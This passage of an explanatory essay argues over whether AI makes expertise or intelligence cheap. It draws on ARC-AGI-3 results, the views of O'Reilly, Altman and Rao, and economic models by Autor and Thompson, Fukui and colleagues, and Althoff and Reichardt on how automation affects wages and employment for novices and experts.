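# The argument that AI makes expertise, rather than intelligence, a commodity

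## What does it mean to say that AI makes expertise, and not intelligence, a commodity?

People who argue that AI makes expertise a commodity say that systems such as ChatGPT and Claude make the knowledge of lawyers, doctors and programmers cheap for everyone, while people who can solve problems that no training prepared them for remain scarce. If they are right, AI's first effect is to lower the price of expert knowledge rather than to replace average workers en masse. Several heads of technology companies say instead that intelligence itself is about to become almost free.

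A tenant with doubts about a clause in a lease she is about to sign can easily find information, since statutes are public and template leases are online. But she lacks someone who has read several hundred leases, knows that this clause is unusual, and can tell her what tends to happen to people who sign it. Until recently, getting that help meant paying a lawyer, and lawyers are scarce because each one takes years to train.

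People like her now ask a chatbot. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,287 people across the UK, which the legal charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot. Many of those disputes were about housing, employment or debt, which legal aid mostly does not cover. The Law Gazette reports that one person pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

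Having an AI read a contract costs almost nothing. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared several systems on legal documents. The cheapest, Jev, read a contract for $0.000228 with 77% accuracy, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was about five points more accurate at roughly six times the cost, still well under a cent. Human readers are not obviously safer. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same team in which leading language models matched or beat junior lawyers at contract review, in less time and for less money. Still, a system with Jev's accuracy is wrong more than a fifth of the time, and the tenant cannot tell where the errors are.

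### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

Expertise is the ability, gained through training or experience, to do specific tasks that most people cannot do. Intelligence is the general ability to solve problems one has not been trained to solve. A commodity is a good whose buyers do not care who supplied it and so choose by price, as they do with wheat or petrol. A novice is someone new to a kind of work, an expert is fully competent in it, and a top individual is one of the few whose work ordinary experts cannot match.

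Expertise earns money only while it is scarce. The labour economist David Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who both make quick decisions to prevent collisions. In 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Autor attributes the difference to the years of training that only controllers need.

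The AI researcher François Chollet distinguished expertise from intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how hard it is to generalise from that practice to the tasks. If two learners start with the same knowledge and spend the same number of hours practising tasks that neither could have foreseen, the more intelligent one ends up better at them. Skill is the output of this learning process. In Chollet's formal version, an "intelligent system" writes a "skill program", a fixed procedure for one task, and the final test scores only the program.

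The distinction matters because developers can give a machine skill without giving it intelligence. They can write the knowledge in by hand, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but was useful only for similar board games. They can also train the machine on huge amounts of data. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. By the same reasoning, a machine trained on every published lease could read leases expertly but fail on a new kind of document.

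Tim O'Reilly, who founded the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, applied this to economics. When the writer Azeem Azhar asked in a Bloomberg article what people will do once intelligence is "suddenly ubiquitous and practically free", O'Reilly replied that expertise, not intelligence, is what is abundant. He describes intelligence at its height as learning what everyone else has learned and then seeing what nobody else saw, and he finds it far more in the people who build AI than in what they build. In his view, creativity, values and taste therefore stay valuable. Steve Jobs, for example, prospered after computers had become a commodity by selling to people who wanted their choice of machine to set them apart. O'Reilly also doubts the quality of the expertise AI supplies. When asked to design a website, ChatGPT included dark patterns (design tricks that push visitors into choices they did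 not intend) because so much of the code in its training data contained them.

The premise that AI models have skill but little intelligence now looks weaker. Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns new things, and the third version puts the player in an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November on its *Results* scoreboard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which came between those two models, used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The number of moves is a fair proxy for how much experience a player needed. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and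 99.9% when its hidden reasoning carried over as well.

ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence, since the games are small, closed and deterministic. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that such tests measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. That objection is reasonable, but it applied equally when the models were failing the tests. Either way, the argument that AI makes expertise, and not intelligence, a commodity can no longer rest on the claim that machines are unable to learn.

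Prices support the distinction more strongly. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted before bonuses, so the same money would have bought some 1,470 human attempts. Having a model read a contract costs a fraction of a cent. In autumn 2026, machines could already do familiar kinds of tasks very cheaply, but learning an unfamiliar one was still expensive. Given how much changed that year, it would be rash to count on the difference lasting.

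### Who says that intelligence is the cheap thing

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the best-known holder of the rival view, that AI makes intelligence a commodity. At an investment conference in March 2026, he spoke of making AI "too cheap to meter", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that he also said people will buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water. The two remarks fit together poorly, and Altman has an obvious interest in the second.

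Bill Gates had said something similar on American television in February 2025. TheWrap's *Bill Gates Predicts We Won’t Need Humans ‘For Most Things’* quotes him as saying that "intelligence is rare — a great doctor or a great teacher" and that AI will make it free within a decade. In the account NBC DFW carried of the same interview, Gates calls expertise rare. The difference is easy to miss because doctors and teachers are experts. Azhar's example, a company that can consult a dozen experts at any time, also describes expertise. O'Reilly's disagreement with Gates and Azhar is largely about which word to use.

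O'Reilly's disagreement with Altman is substantive. Altman expects the cognitive capacity in data centres to exceed that of all humans, perhaps by late 2028, and he expects chief executives and leading scientists to become unable to do their jobs without AI. If that happens, the most able people will not stay ahead of everyone else in the way O'Reilly supposes.

The essayist Venkatesh Rao, in *Commodity Intelligence*, accepts the word "intelligence" but objects to "general". He had built a chatbot on years of his own writing and found it growing dull, because the underlying model kept adding everybody's knowledge and interests to his. He thinks companies that sell language models are selling general knowledge of the kind tested in a school quiz, which so many people have worked over that one supplier's version is as good as another's. People then confuse "generally available" with "universal"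 and imagine something close to omniscience.

Rao cautions that something can be a commodity without most people having it or being able to use it. Gold is a commodity, but most people own little or none. Classical mechanics is in every textbook, but only a small fraction of people can use it fully. Expertise could likewise become a commodity in the strict sense and still be of little help to someone who does not know what to ask about her lease.

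Rao extends the idea even to OpenAI's solution of an 80-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Rao allows that the proof may have been beyond human mathematicians, but says they had spent those decades making the territory familiar. This makes the view hard to test, because a critic can redescribe any success as a reworking of digested material. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a better test, because they contain nothing a model could have digested beyond elementary ideas about objects and space, and the models passed. Rao could reply that some domains turn out to be "unexpectedly playable", meaning they have enough hidden regularity for a machine to get much further than anyone would have guessed.

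### Why cheap judgment differs from cheap information

O'Reilly and Rao don't explain why cheap expertise should lower anyone's pay. Autor offers a mechanism, starting with why computers did not flatten economic hierarchies. Many people expected them to, because they made information widely available. In 2005 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape, marvelled that a 14-year-old in Romania had all the information and software needed to do anything. Autor argues that information is only an input to decisions, such as which treatment to choose or what to put in a legal brief. Once information became cheap, the people who could decide well became more valuable, and the earnings of Americans with college and especially graduate degrees rose steeply. The same computers took over much of the rule-following work of clerks and typists.

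Before AI, computers could not make experts' decisions because those decisions depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Programmers could give a machine only codified knowledge, the kind that people can write down. AI learns from examples, so it also picks up some tacit knowledge and can supply part of an expert's judgment. Computers made that judgment more valuable by making information cheap, whereas AI competes with it. Autor therefore calls AI an "inversion technology" and expects that it could loosen doctors' hold over medical care and lawyers' hold over drafting documents.

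Autor still sees value in training. A nail gun saves a roofer time but is dangerous for a hobbyist, and the workers he has in mind already have some grounding in their field. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024), the working-paper version of the essay, describes the hope that these workers could then rebuild the middle of the American labour market as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". Autor's claim in early 2024 that AI was untrustworthy with facts and did not respect rules has dated, since it is difficult to say this of systems that settle open problems in mathematics. This weakens his contrast between AI and older computers, but it strengthens his point about experts, because machines can now do more of their work.

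### Four claims, and what would count against each

People who say that AI makes expertise a commodity are usually making four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

People who say AI makes expertise a commodity mean that expert knowledge becomes cheap to obtain. The price of an answer has collapsed, but the price of an answer one can safely act on may not have. Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi (2026) argues in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?* that AI has cut the cost of producing knowledge but not the cost of understanding or verifying it. If clients still pay a lawyer's full fee to have a chatbot's advice checked, expertise has not become cheaper for them. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports from the JUSTICE survey that only 6% used a chatbot and nothing else. This gives Jarrahi's argument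 some support, although the figure covers where people went for help, not what they paid.

On this argument, less skilled people also gain the most. Researchers call it levelling when AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones, which narrows the gap between them. Widening, where the stronger performers gain more, would count against the claim. Both could occur at once. An essay from the think tank Brookings argues that AI narrows the gap at the bottom of the skill range, where work is mostly retrieving information, and widens it at the top, where people must judge under uncertainty. The claim would also lose much of its force if novices improved only in assisted performance, with the AI at hand, and fell back to their old level in unassisted performance, without it, because they would not have acquired any expertise themselves.

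Another part of the argument is that top individuals stay distinct. This is false if AI matches them at their own work, either alone or when used by ordinary experts. The claim is also in tension with levelling, because if AI helps the weaker performer more at every level of skill, it must shrink the lead of the very best too. Both claims can be true only if AI stops raising performance somewhere near the level of a competent expert. O'Reilly's view requires such a ceiling, and the dispute with Altman is about whether it exists.

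The remaining claim is that experts lose more from easier entry to their work than from lost jobs. Suppose that a tool let any adult direct aircraft safely after a month's training. Airports would still need controllers, possibly more of them, but their pay would fall from $132,250 towards $33,380. This is simplification, in which people still do a task but technology lowers the skill it requires. In displacement, a machine takes over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. Simplification should lower pay while the number of workers holds steady or grows, so a shrinking workforce whose remaining members earn as much as before would count against the claim. A rise in both pay and numbers would also count against it, and this is plausible if free first advice sends lawyers the housing and debt disputes that nobody used to bring them. Autor later built a model with Neil Thompson that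 addresses which outcome to expect.

### How researchers test such claims

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the AI at random. They might toss a coin for each of 200 paralegals, give an AI assistant to those who get heads, and give everyone the same contracts to work on. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on talent or diligence, the two groups are alike on average, and a gap in their results larger than luck would produce must come from the assistant. To look for levelling, the researchers also need a measure of each person's skill from before the experiment, to compare the gains of weak and strong performers.

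Studies measure performance in different units, such as exam marks or minutes per task, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely a group's scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, and a gain of 0.5 SD moves an average performer above roughly 69% of the original group.

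Researchers can't randomly assign AI to occupations, so studies of pay and hiring often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. If translators' pay rose by 1% over three years while pay in similar but unaffected jobs rose by 4%, the estimated effect of AI is a loss of three percentage points, even though translators' pay went up. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. If something else affected one group more than the other, such as a rise in interest rates that hit technology firms hardest, its effect would be counted as AI's.

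## How does losing the scarcity of a skill differ from losing a job to a machine?

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both followed rules that programmers could write down. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices. Over the next four decades, computers took over much of the work in both occupations. By 2018, there were fewer accounting clerks and they were better paid, while there were more inventory clerks and they were worse paid.

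David Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), distinguish two kinds of harm. A machine may do so many of a worker's tasks that employers need fewer people like her. Or it may do the tasks that kept other people out of her job, so that employers can choose from many more applicants. She may keep her job in the second case, but her skill is no longer scarce.

### What the displacement account predicts

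Most economic work on automation is about displacement. Economists treat production as a set of tasks and suppose that employers give each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose their share of the income from it, and their pay falls if nothing else changes. But usually the product also gets cheaper, customers buy more of it, and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. Pay can rise or fall overall, but it should move in the same direction for two groups who lose similar tasks.

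A cruder version dominates the public debate. Researchers estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do, call that share "exposure", and expect demand for exposed workers to fall. In *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Autor and Thompson (2026) object that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss.

Even the full version does not imply that displaced workers become unemployed. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), almost all the basic models assume full employment and a labour market without friction, so a displaced worker moves straight into other work, possibly at lower pay. They leave out the months of job searching that most people have in mind when they talk about losing a job to a machine.

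Pay can fall because machines displace workers or because a skill becomes less scarce. The number of workers helps to tell these causes apart, since it falls with displacement and holds steady or grows when a skill becomes less scarce.

Economists already apply the displacement account to AI. In the framework of *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), firms that adopt generative AI need fewer junior staff, partly because the AI does junior tasks and partly because each remaining worker gets more done.

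### Expertise as a barrier to entry

Autor and Thompson's model scores every specialised task from 0 to 1 by the expertise it needs, and every worker from 0 to 1 by the expertise she has. A worker can do only the specialised tasks at or below her own score. The model spreads workers evenly along the scale, so 40% of them have expertise of at least 0.6 and 10% have at least 0.9. Any worker can also do generic tasks, such as boxing light items or greeting customers, which the model assumes machines never take over.

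The second assumption is task bundling, which means that whoever holds a job must do all of its tasks that machines don't. Each occupation has a number φ (phi), the level of its hardest task, and contains every specialised task from 0 up to φ, plus some generic ones. Autor and Thompson give the example of professionals who file their own travel claims. An employer would like to give this chore to someone lower-paid, but only the traveller knows why she spent the money. Under bundling, a worker who cannot do the hardest task cannot do the job at all, however good she is at the rest. In other models, such as Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs's, people with less knowledge do the ordinary work and pass the hard problems to people who know more.

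Automation climbs the ladder. At any moment, machines do every specialised task from 0 up to a frontier, I. A worker of expertise e can do occupation φ only if

φ ≤ max(e, I)

So she needs enough expertise for the occupation's hardest task, unless the frontier has already reached that task. Once it has, everyone qualifies.

Another formula gives the share of the occupation's income that goes to the owners of the machines, known as the capital share:

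α(φ) = min(φ, I) / (θ(1 − φ) + φ)

The denominator counts all the occupation's tasks, of which φ are specialised and θ(1 − φ) are generic, where θ (theta) sets how much generic work there is. The numerator counts the tasks that machines do. The model uses a standard Cobb–Douglas production function, in which the machines' share of the income equals their share of the tasks, and workers receive the rest.

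Who gains depends on two more assumptions. Machines must be much more productive than people at the tasks they take over, and demand must be elastic, meaning that customers spend more in total on an occupation's output when its price falls. Autor and Thompson also hold the stock of machines fixed. If firms could add machines freely, all the benefits would eventually reach workers, but they dismiss that case as uninteresting in their slides.

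### One advance, two occupations

Suppose θ = 2 and the frontier rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Occupation 0.6 might be a mid-level technical job, and occupation 0.9 a profession with long training.

| | Occupation 0.6, I = 0.3 | Occupation 0.6, I = 0.6 | Occupation 0.9, I = 0.3 | Occupation 0.9, I = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who qualify | 40% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Specialised tasks left to people | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
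| Generic tasks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Capital share α | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Machines eventually do every specialised task in occupation 0.6, leaving only generic work. People who trained for the job lose because their pay drops to the wage of any other generic job, while those who could not do it before gain a little. The occupation employs more workers than before, and the generic wage rises as automation advances. If the frontier moves past 0.6, the number of workers slowly shrinks again as newer generic occupations with more machinery draw people away.

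The specialists get no warning from their pay. In the model, an occupation's wage rises with every advance of the frontier except the one that reaches its hardest task. As the frontier moves from 0.3 to 0.59, specialists in occupation 0.6 earn more because machines do the easier parts of their work and leave them more time for the rest. When the frontier reaches 0.6, their premium disappears all at once. A worker who concludes from her rising pay that the new tool is good for her could be right for years and then lose that premium.

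In occupation 0.9, the same advance doesn't enable anyone new to do the job, which still only one in ten people can do. Workers' share of the income falls from 73% to 45%, but each worker has 60% more time for every remaining task, and machines do the other tasks cheaply. Workers' pay rises if revenue per worker grows by more than 60%, which it does under the model's assumptions.

A researcher who looked only at exposure would misread both cases. The capital share rises by 27 percentage points in occupation 0.9 and by 21 points in occupation 0.6, yet the workers in occupation 0.9 end up better off.

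### Measuring expertise with a word list

To test the model, Autor and Thompson estimated how expert each occupation's tasks were in 1977 and 2018. They took descriptions of the tasks from two US government catalogues, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and its successor O*NET, and scored them by vocabulary.

The idea is that people use a technical word when it saves them a long explanation and their listeners will know it. Economists say "elasticity" to each other, but to a stranger they would have to say something like "how much one thing changes when another does". Expert words are therefore rare in ordinary texts, and when one appears, the subject is easy to guess. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing about law, medicine and literature, so it does not mark a specialist. Autor and Thompson used a published index, based on school and college reading, that combines a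 word's rarity with how specific it is to a subject. On that index, "luminance" is almost a thousand times less common than "color". They averaged the scores of the words in each task, then of the tasks in each occupation, and expressed the result in standard deviations.

The method produces some odd scores. "Mop" scores as fairly expert because it appears in few school texts, although a correction for words that young children know fixes some of these cases. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Among managers, higher scores go with lower pay, probably because the catalogues describe senior jobs in vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

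Still, occupations with higher scores tend to pay more. Without controls, an occupation one standard deviation more expert paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. With workers' education and broad occupation type held constant, the premium was about 7% in 1980 and 12% in 2018. Autor and Thompson write in their later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, that the 16% to 31% range holds even after such controls, but the earlier paper's regressions do not support that.

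Autor and Thompson then looked for tasks that had come and gone. The two catalogues describe the same task in different words, so they used an OpenAI model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. If a 1977 task had a close enough match in 2018, they counted it as retained, and otherwise as removed. They counted a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. They set the cut-off by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. For file clerks, operating a keypunch to put data on cards was a removed task and entering data into a computer was an added one, though some people would call that the same task with a better tool.

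### What happened to 303 occupations

The data cover 303 occupations, which together make up nearly all civilian employment in the US, from 1980 to 2018. These are the main estimates, each relative to other occupations and with the other kind of change held constant:

| Change over a decade | Pay | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise of the tasks rises by 0.1 SD | up 1.8% | down 5% |
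| Number of tasks rises by 10% | up 3.3% | up 14% |

The bottom row shows what the displacement account predicts. Occupations with more to do pay better and employ more people, and occupations that lose tasks employ fewer. The top row shows the new finding, that pay rises and employment falls when work becomes more expert, and the reverse happens when it becomes less expert. How the change comes about matters little for pay, since removing simple tasks and adding difficult ones both go with higher pay.

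Both kinds of clerk fit this well. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Software had taken over basic bookkeeping and left them to solve problems. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Systems now tracked the stock and worked out prices, which left people to count, weigh and shelve the goods. Proofreaders resemble the accounting clerks. According to the slides, their numbers fell by 60% over the same period, while their pay rose by 44%, compared with 20% in other occupations.

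These average tendencies are weak. The change in expertise alone explains under 4% of the variation in pay growth between occupations and about 2% of the variation in employment growth, so someone who knew only that a job requires less expertise than before could predict very little about its future pay or employment.

These correlations also leave the cause open, since employers may remove the difficult tasks from a job because it is already in decline. Autor and Thompson therefore looked at routine tasks, which computers are known to have taken over. They had GPT-4.1 classify every task as abstract, routine or manual. Routine work made up 66% of the tasks that disappeared and 17% of those that appeared. They then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if all its 1977 routine tasks had vanished, and found that this predicted later changes in pay. Relative pay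 fell in occupations whose routine tasks had been their hardest ones and rose where those tasks had been minor chores.

For employment, the prediction failed in the full sample, where the estimate was −0.016 with a standard error of 0.040, indistinguishable from zero. It held, at −0.163, only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that automation and imports had nearly eliminated: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and people who ran lathes and milling machines. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that these four contradict their assumption that every job keeps some tasks machines can't do. Dropping them is reasonable for testing the model on the jobs it was built for, but much less so for judging whether workers in general should worry about displacement, because these workers were displaced.

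### Were the accounting clerks displaced after all?

The model has trouble explaining what happened to accounting clerks. Anyone who held the job in 1980 had to do the difficult parts as well as the easy ones, so taking away the easy parts disqualifies nobody. In the worked example, the number of workers in occupation 0.9 therefore stayed the same and fell only relative to occupation 0.6. But about half a million real accounting clerk jobs disappeared. Autor and Thompson attribute this to fewer people qualifying when a job becomes more expert, but nothing in their equations makes the pool of qualified people shrink.

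In a footnote they concede that another explanation is plausible. Software may have made each clerk so productive that businesses got all the bookkeeping they wanted from fewer clerks. The model excludes this case because it assumes elastic demand. If this explanation is right, the half-million were displaced in the ordinary sense, and average pay rose partly because the lowest-paid clerks left.

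Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, think the hardest task governs entry less rigidly than the model assumes, because workers can make up for weakness at one task with strength at another. In their version, the barrier to entry can lie anywhere between the average difficulty of the tasks and the difficulty of the hardest. If a job has two equally important tasks, one needing two months of training and the other ten, the strict rule puts the barrier at ten months, and it stays there if software takes over the easy task. If the barrier is the average, it starts at six months and rises to ten, so the job becomes harder to enter. Their version fits the accounting clerks better. It also fits what Autor and Thompson measured, which was the average expertise of an occupation's tasks, although their theory is about the maximum.

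The inventory clerks are stronger evidence. Online shopping greatly increased demand for warehouse work, which alone should have raised pay. Since the number of clerks nearly tripled while their pay fell, the supply of people able to do the job must have grown even faster than demand. It is unclear who bore the loss. The clerks of 1980 may have taken pay cuts, or cheaper recruits may have pulled the average down while existing workers' pay held up. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the two effects across all the occupations they studied but did not have enough data.

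### Does AI work the same way?

All the numbers in the test predate ChatGPT. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive", and according to the slides, the paper "predicts the past". Computers of that era took over only the tasks that people could write rules for. According to Autor and Thompson's essay and Autor's earlier one, AI does not have that limit, so which tasks it takes first is an important open question.

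In the formal model, machines take over the least expert of the specialised tasks first and work up. Autor and Thompson note that the general structure allows any order, and that they chose this one to represent machines encroaching on ever more specialised skills. Their essay gives examples of the opposite order, such as the factories of the Industrial Revolution, which first replaced skilled artisans like handloom weavers and left people the simple work of feeding the machines.

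In the worked example, AI could instead take over only the hardest tasks in occupation 0.9, those between 0.6 and 0.9. It would do as much of the job as when the frontier stood at 0.3, and the capital share would still be 27%. But a worker would need expertise of only 0.6, so 40% of people would qualify instead of 10%, giving the experts four times as many potential competitors. The same amount of automation raises the experts' pay when it starts with the easiest tasks.

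The essay applies this reasoning to senior and junior software engineers. AI writes boilerplate code and does routine debugging for senior engineers, which leaves them with architecture and design, so their pay should rise. Writing working code is the expert part of a junior engineer's job, so Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower junior engineers' pay. Employment may grow, however, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill enter the field.

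In medicine, AI systems that can diagnose complex conditions would take over one of doctors' most expert tasks. Nurse practitioners could then do and earn more, while doctors' pay might fall. However, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes that licensing rules also set the level of expertise a job requires. If only a licensed physician may sign off on a diagnosis, the share of people who qualify stays the same, however good the AI is. Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to resist any change.

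Early evidence on AI favours the pay half of the theory over the employment half:

- Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, whose work appears in King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), examined job postings in 39 countries. After the release of ChatGPT, postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate. Hosseini and Lichtinger report the pay result from the same research: advertised wages rose where automation made the remaining work more expert, and did not rise where it made the work less expert.
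- Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that US vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior developers. This counts against the essay's suggestion that entry-level employment might grow. Vacancies are not the same as jobs, but displacement explains the fall more easily.
- *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which occupations prone to automation saw simpler skill requirements and lower demand at the same time. Simplification did not bring in a crowd of new workers there.
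- PwC's *Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) classes 52% of jobs as moving towards less expert tasks and 22% as moving towards more expert ones. In PwC's *AI's surprising impact on job creation and wages* (2026), the jobs becoming more expert are the ones growing faster, the reverse of the model's prediction. PwC is a consultancy, and its measure of expertise draws on Klein Teeselink and Carey's, so this is not independent evidence.

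This suggests that, in the short run, workers whose expert tasks go to AI may face lower demand before they face more competition. An employer can stop advertising a post in a week, but few people change careers within three years because a job has become easier to enter. This does not refute the model, which describes where an economy settles once workers have had time to move.

The same workers could also lose the scarcity of their skill in one decade and their jobs in the next. Amazon's inventory systems took the thinking out of warehouse work, and many people took the resulting jobs. The company now plans to replace more than half a million of those jobs with robots, and the essay cites a newspaper's expectation that the remaining roles could become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

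The distinction between the two losses holds only while some work is left for people. In the model, the generic tasks always provide some. The essay also describes a future in which machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour loses all scarcity value and "most people would have nothing to sell". Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will still be working in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

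The kind of loss also determines who gets help. One of the essay's proposals is wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a new job at lower pay. An American scheme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade covered half the gap for a limited time. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years than similar ineligible workers, not counting the payments. Autor and Thompson's version would likewise cover only people who lose a job involuntarily and then find another. An inventory clerk who kept her job while her wage fell from $14.30 towards $12.43 would get nothing.

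## What do economic models predict for novices, experts and wages?

Autor and Thompson argue that the inventory clerks' pay fell because more people became able to do the job. Other economists have modelled how pay changes when technology makes work easier, and they disagree about who gains.

### Workers who are easier to replace

Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, attribute low pay to workers' weak bargaining power. Steinsson worked at McDonald's in the 1990s and recalls that salting the hamburger was the only step in preparing a meal that took any skill. Such a restaurant can replace an employee within days, so it has little reason to pay well.

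In their model, a job consists of many tasks, and people do all of them. When a firm standardises a task, the result depends on its equipment and no longer on the worker. A push-button espresso machine makes the same coffee whoever presses the button, while hand-made coffee depends on the barista. The output of the job, A, is

A = z^s × ω^(1−s)

where z is the quality of the firm's technology, ω (omega) is how well the worker suits the job, and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardised.

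Suppose one call-centre agent can resolve four complaints an hour, another can resolve only one, and the firm's software is good enough for five (z = 5).

| Share of tasks standardised | Stronger agent | Weaker agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 1.15 |

Both agents get more done, but the weaker one gains far more. If the software could handle only two complaints an hour, standardising half the tasks would cut the stronger agent's output from 4 to 2.8. Firms with good technology therefore have the most reason to standardise.

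Pay can fall while output rises because of what an empty job is worth to the firm. Fukui and colleagues assume that jobs are durable, so if a barista leaves, the café still has its machine and its counter. A café that needs a gifted barista may search for months. One with a push-button machine can hire the next applicant, so losing an employee costs it little. In the model, the average wage at a firm is

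wage = η × (A − V) + (1 − η) × U

Here A is average output per worker, V is what an unfilled job is worth to the firm, and U is what being unemployed is worth to the worker. The number η (eta) is the share of the gains from hiring that goes to workers, which Fukui and colleagues set at 0.5. If A is 100, V is 15 and U is 10, the wage is 47.5. If standardising then raises A to 125 and V to 46, the wage falls to 44.5, although average output per worker is a quarter higher.

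Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to American firms in 1980 and then let firms pay to standardise further. They set the cost of standardising so that the model matched the 4.3-percentage-point rise between 1980 and 2023 in the share of workers employed by firms with more than 10,000 staff. In the simulation, these very large firms raised the standardised share of tasks from 0.5 to about 0.63. Their output per worker rose by more than 25%, and their wages fell by about 8%. Their pay premium over small firms fell from more than 50% to about 30%. In the data it fell from almost 60% to about 20%, so the model accounts for much of the change.

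Pay at a firm falls in this way only if the firm standardises more than its competitors. If all firms were alike and standardised equally, workers would keep the same share of output, because an employee whom McDonald's could easily replace could just as easily move to Burger King. This condition matters for AI, although the paper does not model it. A warehouse system that only one retailer owns gives that retailer an advantage over its workers, whereas a chatbot that every firm can rent is closer to the case where workers' share does not change.

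The economist Seula Kim (2026), in *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”*, points out that the model's results depend heavily on jobs being durable, meaning that they continue to exist when unfilled. When Fukui and colleagues assume instead that an unfilled job disappears, standardising still lowers wages, but it also lowers output per worker, and the workers' share rises. Durable jobs are more plausible for a shop with a till to staff than for a law firm that can leave a junior post unfilled, so the model probably fits warehouses better than offices.

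Kim also notes that the model leaves out training and quitting, although workers may quit more often when a firm makes them replaceable. She asks for direct evidence that large firms have standardised more, since better working conditions or closer monitoring could also explain why they no longer pay much more than small ones. Fukui and colleagues have indirect evidence from surveys of human resources managers. At firms with more than 5,000 staff, the median cost of hiring someone was about a third of that at firms with fewer than 100. But the surveys covered only members of a professional association, and large firms may hire more cheaply for other reasons.

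The model also captures little about expertise, because all its workers are identical until they meet an employer and find out how well they suit that job. The stronger agent in the example might be the weaker one at another call centre, so no worker in the model remains a novice or an expert for long.

### Tasks that need less skill

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model workers who have lasting differences in five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Workers choose occupations and learn by doing tasks somewhat above their level. AI can automate a task, simplify it, or augment it by making everyone faster at it.

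In the model, simplification helps weaker workers most because it reduces the productivity they lose by being underqualified. Skill requirements run from 1 to 7, and a worker who falls short of a task's requirement loses productivity in proportion to the square of the gap. A worker who meets it loses nothing. From pay data, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that a one-point gap in one skill lowers productivity by 4.3%, so a two-point gap lowers it by about 16%. Suppose drafting a contract requires a verbal skill of 5 and a trainee has 3. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, her loss shrinks from 16% to 4.3% and she gets about 14% more done, while a lawyer who already has a skill of 5 gains nothing.

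Two effects then narrow the pay gap. Within an occupation, weaker workers become nearly as productive as stronger ones. Weaker workers can also move into occupations they couldn't do before, and the extra competition lowers relative pay there.

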